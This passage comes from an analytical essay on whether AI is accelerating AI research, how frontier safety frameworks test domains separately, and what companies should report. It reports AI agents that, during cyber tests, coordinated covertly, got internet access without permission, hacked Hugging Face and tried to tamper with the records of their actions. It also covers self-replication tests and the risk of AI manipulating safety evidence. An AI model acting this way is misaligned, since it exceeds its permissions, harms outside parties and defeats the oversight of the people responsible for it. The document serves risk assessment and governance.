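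Each company therefore seems to have had one doubling, about a year apart. Coding agents weren't good enough in 2024 for anyone to credit them with OpenAI's doubling. If both doublings came from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, coding agents may explain much less of Anthropic's acceleration than METR thinks.

METR's answer is partly compatible with this, because METR already attributes much of the change in late 2025 to other causes and argues that AI is why the fast pace has continued. But OpenAI's faster pace in 2024 also continued, without much help from agents, so the continued pace alone doesn't show that AI is responsible. METR's judgment depends on the redacted evidence. Its public data on optimisation outside the AI companies show no clear acceleration either, though companies may be keeping their own improvements secret.

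The trend could also combine a single jump with a smaller change of pace. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that the scores fit a substantial jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, plus a pace 1.63 times the earlier one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a jump with no change of pace, but argues that the scores of unreleased models rule this out because they came after the jump and kept rising quickly. As Anthropic added recent internal models to the data, the estimated ratio of the new pace to the old rose from about 1.7 to 1.9.

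Sceptics also have reason to distrust industry-wide trends, which can accelerate even when no single company does. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, gives the example of revenue. OpenAI's has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. At those rates, their combined growth speeds up as Anthropic's share of the total rises. Similarly, the best score on a benchmark index can start rising faster when a company that was already improving quickly takes the lead.

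These objections lower the best estimate of the acceleration more than they cast doubt on its existence. Even in dprkay's version, progress is over 60% faster. They cast much more doubt on the claim that AI caused 80% of the acceleration, because the evidence for that figure isn't public.

### What a real doubling would imply

Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, considers it the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) mainly argues that doubling the overall pace would require making researchers much more than twice as fast.

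The argument has three steps. First, AI improves through better software and more training compute. If training compute grew no faster than before, software progress must have more than doubled, perhaps to between 2 and 3 times its old pace. Second, software progress depends on researchers' labour and on compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and can partly replace each other (an elasticity of substitution of 1), speeding up software progress 2 to 3 times through labour alone takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Third, faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace for months takes still more labour. Cotra's rough estimate is about 10 times as much, as if each researcher had ten days to work for every calendar day.

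That is close to the 12-fold speed-up in Anthropic's staff polls, but two such uncertain numbers can easily agree by chance. The calculation is also very sensitive to METR's estimate. If software used to supply half of all progress, then for overall progress to become twice as fast, software progress would have to become three times as fast and labour would have to rise ninefold. If overall progress sped up only 1.4 times, software progress would have to be 1.8 times as fast and labour would have to rise a little over threefold, which would still be a big change.

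If AI really has made researchers ten times faster, the next models should speed them up further. Cotra says a naive extrapolation would then lead to superintelligence within a year, and Mowshowitz thinks that on such an extrapolation full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away. Both treat this as a warning about where the trend leads rather than a certainty. The reported speedup surprised some well-informed people, including Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who according to Mowshowitz had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

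The first two steps of Cotra's argument are sound if the acceleration is real, and they explain why doubling the rate of progress matters much more than doubling the amount of code. The extrapolation is much less certain because it requires each gain in capability to keep producing a similar or larger gain in research, even as ideas get harder to find and experiments compete for chips.

### Improving and getting better at improving

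A system can improve without getting better at improving. For example, a chess player who studies for the same number of hours each year may get stronger without learning any faster. Recursive self-improvement is stronger than ordinary improvement because each gain helps produce the next one.

Some published AI agents rewrite parts of their own code. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Sakana AI and researchers at the University of British Columbia presented in 2025, raised its score on a set of real software problems from 20% to 50% this way. Weco's AIDE², from July 2026, also revises its own tools or code. A higher score after such changes shows that the agent got better at the task, which is easily confused with getting better at improving itself. The next round of changes could still be slower, more expensive or less useful.

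The Darwin Gödel Machine provides a little evidence of the stronger kind. It improved more than a version in which the part that made the changes stayed fixed, so some of its improvements probably helped it make further ones. But the language model inside it never changed, and there is only so much to gain from improving the software around it.

Scores over time can mislead about whether an agent is getting better at making improvements. Suppose an agent needs 100 hours of computing to raise its score from 20 to 30, and another 100 hours to go from 30 to 40. If the second ten points were harder to get, the agent may have become better at making improvements even though its pace stayed the same, and if they were easier, it may have become worse. It would be fairer to give the old and new versions the same program to improve and the same amount of computing, then compare the results. Companies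 could do something similar in their own research by giving equivalent teams models from different generations.

### Whether the acceleration sustains itself

The public evidence suggests that work at Anthropic on well-specified tasks has accelerated, probably with AI as a major cause. It doesn't show that the acceleration is self-sustaining, because Anthropic was adding chips and staff throughout the period. METR's main analysis also fits a single straight line to the year after October 2025, so it gives an average pace and can't show whether the pace was still rising.

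Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's case for a software explosion, takes the METR report's findings as strong evidence that full automation of AI research will come sooner, but only moderate evidence that an explosion would follow (Davidson, 2026, *Updates from METR report*). AI's contribution to research labour has grown faster than he expected. A doubling of progress is also evidence against the strictest theories of a compute bottleneck, which imply that extra labour would hardly have helped. But compute could still become a bottleneck later, and some improvements may work only on ever larger models.

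Davidson adds that some of the faster progress may have come from unusually productive ideas, such as reinforcement learning for reasoning, rather than from extra research effort. That would raise the estimate of how much progress a given amount of research produces, but finding those ideas could equally have been luck. Cunningham and colleagues earlier calculated that Anthropic was somewhat below the self-sustaining threshold, but their estimate was uncertain enough that the new figures could place it on either side.

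Measurements in 2027 should be more informative. If Anthropic's pace rose from twice to three or four times the old rate while its chips and staff grew no faster than before, the most likely explanation would be a strengthening feedback loop between better AI and faster AI research. If the pace stayed near twice the old rate, the result would be harder to interpret, because AI might be contributing more each month but only enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

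## What uneven progress means for risk assessment and testing

Developers and governments already test AI mostly one domain at a time. This suits a technology that is much further ahead in cyber than in robotics, because testers can concentrate on the abilities closest to causing harm. But if AI research speeds up, as METR found at Anthropic, test results could be out of date soon after they are published.

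### Which domains the frameworks cover

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability: biology and chemistry, cyber, and AI self-improvement. The company was rewriting the framework by August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has four thresholds, which cover known chemical and biological weapons, new chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research.

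The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also covers harmful manipulation, meaning AI that systematically changes people's beliefs or behaviour in dangerous ways. The European Union's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. In the table, "yes" means that the document sets a threshold or requires an assessment.

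| Domain | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 | EU Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyber attack | Yes | No separate threshold | Yes | Yes |
| AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes | A capability to consider |
| Misaligned AI or loss of control | No tracked category | Yes | Yes, at an early stage | Yes |
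| Harmful manipulation | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Robotics | No | Named, but not tested | No | Control of physical systems is a capability to consider |

None of the four requires developers to measure how well their AI controls robots. Anthropic does name robotics, alongside energy, weapons development and AI itself, as a field where very fast research could threaten international security or upset the balance of power. But its concern is AI that does robotics research, not AI that controls robots. Of these fields, it currently tests only AI research. It says this is because the work suits AI's current strengths, is easier to assess than work in other fields, and could make all the other threats arrive quickly if it sped up.

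Leaving robots out is reasonable while they fail at most unfamiliar tasks. But it means nobody is formally watching for the point at which AI needs far fewer people to keep it running. Reaching that point would remove one of the main protections that a robotics lag provides.

Anthropic's lack of a cyber threshold is more surprising, because the company restricted Mythos Preview over the model's hacking ability. Its formal thresholds therefore don't cover everything it treats as dangerous. Such omissions matter beyond one company because lawmakers have borrowed from company frameworks. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes these frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Laws now influence company frameworks too. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the Californian law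 and the EU Code.

### Why test domains separately

The best reason to rate each area separately is that dangerous capabilities arrive at different times. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in cyber, High in biology and below High in AI self-improvement. With a single overall rating, the company would have had to either treat the model as equally dangerous in all three areas or average the ratings and understate the cyber risk.

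Separate ratings also show which safeguards a developer needs first, although developers don't always prepare them in time. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, when OpenAI published its framework in April 2025, it had not yet specified how it would respond to a Critical rating in any domain. Cyber reached that level less than a year and a half later, and OpenAI had to strengthen its safeguards while finishing the model.

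Testing also requires specialists, because someone who can build a simulated network to attack usually can't tell whether a model's instructions for an experiment would work. AISI therefore varies its mix of methods by domain, including automatically scored questions, long written tasks, expert attempts to bypass safeguards, and trials that measure uplift.

Finally, developers can aim safeguards at the dangerous domains without restricting other uses. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, are the same underlying model. Fable is available to the public and has strong safeguards in cyber and biology, but a schoolteacher loses very little by using it. Organisations in cyber security or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos, so a security team can still get the full model to protect its own systems. Without domain tests, Anthropic would have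 known much less about which requests to block.

This arrangement leaves the dangerous ability inside the public model, so anyone who gets round the safeguards has something close to Mythos. In its tests up to October 2025, AISI found ways round the safeguards of every system it examined, though the difficulty varied greatly. For certain kinds of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to break one model as another released six months apart from it. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that for eleven months it had failed to notice a gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests. The company then raised its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

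### What domain tests can miss

Critics suspect that testers focus mainly on what is easy to measure, and Anthropic's explanation for testing AI research but not robotics or energy partly supports them. A partial defence is that tasks that are easy to score are also easy to train on, so AI is often improving fastest in the areas that are easiest to test. This defence holds well for cyber but poorly for biology, where multiple-choice scores suggested far more ability than novices showed at a laboratory bench. Where the easy test is misleading, a government learns more from an expensive trial every year or two than from another set of questions.

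Harm may also come from a combination of abilities, none of which looks alarming on its own. Suppose, for illustration, that a harmful project has three stages and people without AI succeed at each stage half the time, so they complete the whole project 12.5% of the time. If AI raises the success rate at every stage to 80%, three separate tests would each show a moderate improvement, but people would complete the project 51% of the time, about four times as often.

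The Hugging Face break-in was a real case of AI agents combining different abilities. Chan and colleagues describe how OpenAI ran roughly 1,200 agents on cyber tests, with each agent supposedly isolated from the others. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, obtained internet access without permission, hacked into Hugging Face to get private information and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. Evaluators would have learned little about the coordination or the attempted cover-up from a score for hacking skill.

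Testers can respond by adding exercises that run from start to finish and by treating loss of control as a separate subject. AISI already treats it separately, for example by testing whether models can copy themselves onto other computers. The success rate on these simplified tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, though AISI had seen no evidence of models trying this spontaneously. The response is sensible, but tests of combined abilities are harder to build and score, and no set of them could cover every combination. Incident reports therefore matter as much as tests, since real incidents involve combinations nobody thought to try.

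Tests also stop being informative once models do too well on them. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. It still judged, based partly on past trends and information from Anthropic, that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. METR (2026) based its preliminary assessment of Mythos 5.1 mainly on scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee, all provided by Anthropic. METR ran only a few tests itself, over ten working days.

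When AI systems score near the maximum on a test, testers can write a harder one. Cyber testers have done this by using current products instead of puzzles. This works less well in AI research, where the next harder task might be a month-long project with no agreed right answer. Anthropic has moved towards an approach in which a developer must make a strong argument that its systems are safe, using any relevant evidence. This avoids depending on one saturated test, but an argument is harder to check than a score, especially when much of the evidence is private.

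The most serious objection is that a general improvement could raise capabilities in every domain at once. If one new model crossed thresholds in cyber, biology and AI research together, a tester who had planned to examine them in order of urgency would be unprepared. This could happen, since AISI found rapid improvement in every domain it tested and benchmark scores tend to rise together.

Domain testing can still work despite the objection if testers don't follow the order too rigidly. They could run a short, cheap test of every important new model in every domain, including those that seem years from danger, and save the expensive specialist tests for domains where the model is close to a threshold or has improved unexpectedly. A sudden rise in a general index would be a reason to run all the specialist tests sooner. Even after a general jump, the dangers might not arrive together, because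 domains start at different distances from their thresholds and some depend on physical work.

### Why AI research is not just another domain

When a model gets better at hacking, the last cyber test goes out of date, but a model that gets better at AI research can make every test out of date, because it speeds up the arrival of better models in all domains. It can also make forecasts wrong. If a government expects AI to reach a dangerous level in biology in two years at the current pace, and the pace doubles, it has one year, even though nothing about biology has changed. The forecast would be off by less if the danger depended partly on laboratory practice or if only software progress sped up, but it would still give too late a date.

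If a developer tests its models every six months and the pace of progress doubles, the models will make what used to be a year's progress between tests. For example, if time horizons had been doubling every four months, they would have grown about 2.8-fold between tests. If they now double every two months, they will grow eightfold.

Safety margins shrink in the same way. Suppose the developer tests every six months and considers a model safe to use if it is at least a year's progress below a threshold. At the old pace, the developer has at least six months after the next test to build safeguards before its models reach the threshold. At double the pace, the model's successors could reach the threshold on the day of that test. To keep its old margin, the developer would have to test every three months, or schedule tests by the amount of progress instead of by date. It would also have to build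 its safeguards in half the time, and testing more often wouldn't speed up that work.

AI research also differs from cyber and biology in that the most important users are the developer's own staff. Anthropic's limits on Fable 5's help with AI development may slow competitors or outsiders who want to build dangerous systems, but they don't affect what Anthropic does with its unreleased models. A company could refuse to release a model, satisfy every rule about public access, and still use the model to build a much stronger one. Keeping a model private removes most of the danger from misuse in cyber and biology, but it is less effective in AI research because much of the danger there comes from private use.

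Anthropic defines its threshold for automated research with this in mind. A model can meet it in either of two ways:

1. It could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.
2. The company observes or expects "dramatic acceleration", meaning that AI's overall capabilities improve twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to research. Automation must plausibly be a substantial cause, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still more acceleration.

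The baseline for the second condition is the fastest rate of progress the company sustained over at least three generations of models. Doubling that rate means making two years' progress in one. If training compute and efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, so a year at double the rate must bring an 81-fold gain. Doubling researchers' productivity would not normally be enough to achieve that.

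### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes regular reports on the risks of its models, and METR has reviewed the sections on automated research in two of them. In the February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or any of its weaker models causing a catastrophe by automating research. In May, METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate.

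Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy were saturated by then, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Among other criticisms of the survey, METR noted that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also pointed out that Anthropic's reasoning left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

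METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated an important field. That lack of reports is weaker evidence for AI research than for most fields, because a company could automate much of its own AI research before outsiders heard about it.

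Anthropic's August report, which covered February to July, still rated the overall risk from automated research as low, though ai.rud.is notes that Anthropic expressed this with less conviction because its best task-based tests had saturated. The public version said that AI was still speeding up research by a factor of less than two. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low. METR used numbers from the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

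In its review of the August section, published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Both can be true because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger.

The delay of almost four months between 15 July and the review is more worrying than the disagreement. If Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before, it made progress in that time that would previously have taken more than seven months, and it had newer models by the time the public learned that the July ones might have crossed the threshold.

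External reviews can also differ greatly in thoroughness, so readers who know only that a report was reviewed can't tell how closely it was checked. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) described their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight. They assessed that part of the August report using only the company's internal version of it, whereas METR had extensive private data for the section on automated research.

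Whether Anthropic has since met the formal threshold for dramatic acceleration is disputed. Cotra notes that Anthropic said in its stock market listing filing that it "may imminently meet" the definition, but concludes that it already has, based on METR's findings and the wording of the policy. That is a fair reading of METR's central estimate, but METR would not have been surprised by a true speed-up of 1.3 times, which would fall well short of the threshold. The answer also depends on the choice of baseline, because some of the apparent acceleration may have come from Anthropic catching up with methods OpenAI already had.

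A threshold of exactly two is therefore of limited use when the measurement could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. A company that waits until it is sure will probably act late. It would be safer to prepare the required safeguards once a crossing is plausible, and to wait for certainty only before decisions that are hard to reverse.

Companies may also be tempted to change their thresholds. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, its developer will change the threshold or find a way to ignore it. He also expects developers to act when a model is obviously risky but technically below the threshold. He would rather they honoured thresholds in both cases, because a commitment provides little assurance if a company keeps it only while it still agrees with it. Some revision is unavoidable, since nobody knew in 2023 how to measure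 automated research. But a company that revises a threshold just after reaching it should at least have to explain the change to an outside reviewer.

### Attack and defence in each domain

How much warning a society needs depends on how quickly it can defend itself, and AI speeds up some defences more than others. Chan and colleagues think cyber threats and countermeasures could keep pace with each other because both are largely digital.

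Defenders keep pace with attackers only if they install fixes quickly. AI therefore probably helps large software companies defend themselves about as much as it helps attackers, but it could make hospitals, schools and small businesses less safe for several years.

In biology, more of the defence is physical. If a vaccine took three months to design and nine months to manufacture, ship and administer, AI that made the design work ten times faster would cut the total by less than a quarter, from 12 months to 9.3. Attackers also depend on laboratory work, but they don't have to make and deliver millions of doses.

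Until robots can build and run vaccine factories, the speed of defence against an outbreak will depend on how many factories, trained workers and stored supplies exist when it starts.

For AI research, defence means keeping control of the systems that do the work. AI can help by monitoring other AI systems or looking for flaws in their behaviour. But Chan and colleagues call reliable oversight by AI an unsolved problem and say recent generations of systems have become harder to oversee. Anthropic also warns that once AI does much of the research behind a risk assessment, it might be able to manipulate the evidence. More AI labour would then produce more safety research without making anyone more confident in the results. People may have to check the most important parts themselves, which would make human attention the bottleneck, as factories are in biology.

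### Which safeguards to build first

The order in which to start building safeguards depends on the latest date at which work on each can start, which is the date the danger arrives minus the time the defence takes to build. Starting in the order in which the dangers are likely to arrive, which would put cyber first, is right only if all the safeguards take equally long to build.

Suppose, with invented figures, that AI will become much more dangerous in cyber in one year and in biology in three, and that cyber defences take six months to build and biological defences take four years. Work on cyber defences can wait six months, but work on biological defences is already a year late, even though the biological danger is further away. If faster AI research halves both times to danger, work on cyber defences has to start immediately and work on biological defences is two and a half years late.

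Work on the slowest defences should therefore start first, even if tests in that domain are still reassuring. In biology, these defences include stocks of protective equipment, spare manufacturing capacity and better treatments. Chan and colleagues argue more generally that legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years, so they would come too late if governments waited for the capability to arrive. They also warn that the order of AI's advances could increase the risk, for example if models gain dangerous biological abilities before developers have adequate safeguards against misuse.

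Safeguards on the models themselves can delay harm, but not for years. Developers can add a classifier or restrict access within weeks, so these measures are the natural first response in every domain. In cyber, however, open-weight models have recently matched closed ones after only 4 to 7 months. If biology followed a similar pattern, restricting the leading models would protect people for months, while physical defences would take years to put in place.

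Model safeguards also require computing power, which limits how widely developers will use them. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. If chips are scarce, a company in a race has a strong incentive to monitor only the riskiest work. That makes good domain tests more valuable, because the company can use them to identify where monitoring is worth the extra computing.

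In AI research, the most urgent safeguards are inside the companies. Anthropic plans an "eyes on everything" system that would centrally record all critical development work and use AI to search the records for security threats, worrying behaviour by staff or AI systems, and training data that conflicts with its published principles. It also recommends that developers at this threshold be able to resist even malicious employees with full access, including the chief executive. It doesn't promise to meet the industry-wide standard by itself, because it thinks a company that paused alone could leave the field to less careful competitors. Without that promise, the strongest safeguards depend on other companies or governments acting too.

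Robotics needs little of this testing yet. Occasional measurements of how much paid work robots do without help would be enough to show whether robotics is catching up, and would cost much less than preparing for a danger that may be a decade away. Military drones are an exception, but armed forces and arms-control bodies are better placed to assess them than chatbot developers are.

### What companies should have to report

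Every recommendation so far depends on knowing how fast AI research is going, and most of the evidence is inside a few companies. Chan and colleagues observe that existing reporting rules either don't properly cover AI that companies use for their own research or don't specify what to measure. They propose that governments consider requiring standard reports, which would go to governments and independent auditors and cover three subjects:

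| Purpose | What companies would report |
|---|---|
| To judge whether an intelligence explosion is likely | How far compute, data, hard-to-automate tasks and long training runs hold back progress, and how research spending divides between people, experiments and running AI researchers |
| To notice one starting | The share of research contributions that come from AI, and how fast algorithms are becoming more efficient |
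| To judge whether people are still in control | How the company decides to use a new system more widely, where AI takes part in important research decisions, who oversees it, and any incidents |

The first set would help settle the disputes over *r* and compute. The second is closest to an alarm, but it would need careful definitions, because a company could raise the share of contributions from AI just by counting small code changes, and an efficiency figure can depend on the size of the model used for comparison. The third set would be useful even if no explosion happened, because the Hugging Face agents got out of control at today's pace of progress.

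Reporting to governments and auditors rather than publicly would answer companies' main objection to disclosure. A regulator with a duty of confidentiality could see the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment without passing it on to competitors. The public would still have to trust the regulator, but at present it has to trust a process in which the company chooses its reviewer, decides how much to show and can redact the result. Mowshowitz favours a blunter method and endorses a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena could produce the facts once, but tracking an acceleration requires repeating the same measurements every few months.

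Chan and colleagues also suggest that governments could go beyond reports by requiring independent testing before a company uses a new system internally, or by placing auditors or supervisors inside certain companies. The United States already does something similar with nuclear power stations and banks. Testing before internal use would address the problem of secrecy in AI research, since a company could no longer use a powerful model for months before anyone outside examined it. It would also delay the company's work, and a badly designed rule could let a government slow down every developer except one it favoured.

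One proposal is to apply the strictest requirements to companies at the frontier of AI research ability, or to all companies above some meaningful level. A fixed level is easier to enforce but would cover more and more companies as the technology spread. A rule for the frontier alone would spare smaller companies, but it could miss a less careful company that was a few months behind.

Their list concentrates on AI research, so it would be worth adding how fast each company's unreleased models are improving in cyber, biology and physical tasks, measured separately. If research accelerated but only software abilities improved faster, governments would know the gap with physical work was widening and could concentrate on digital threats. If scores in biology also started rising faster, governments would have less time than earlier forecasts assumed to build defences that are slow to put in place.
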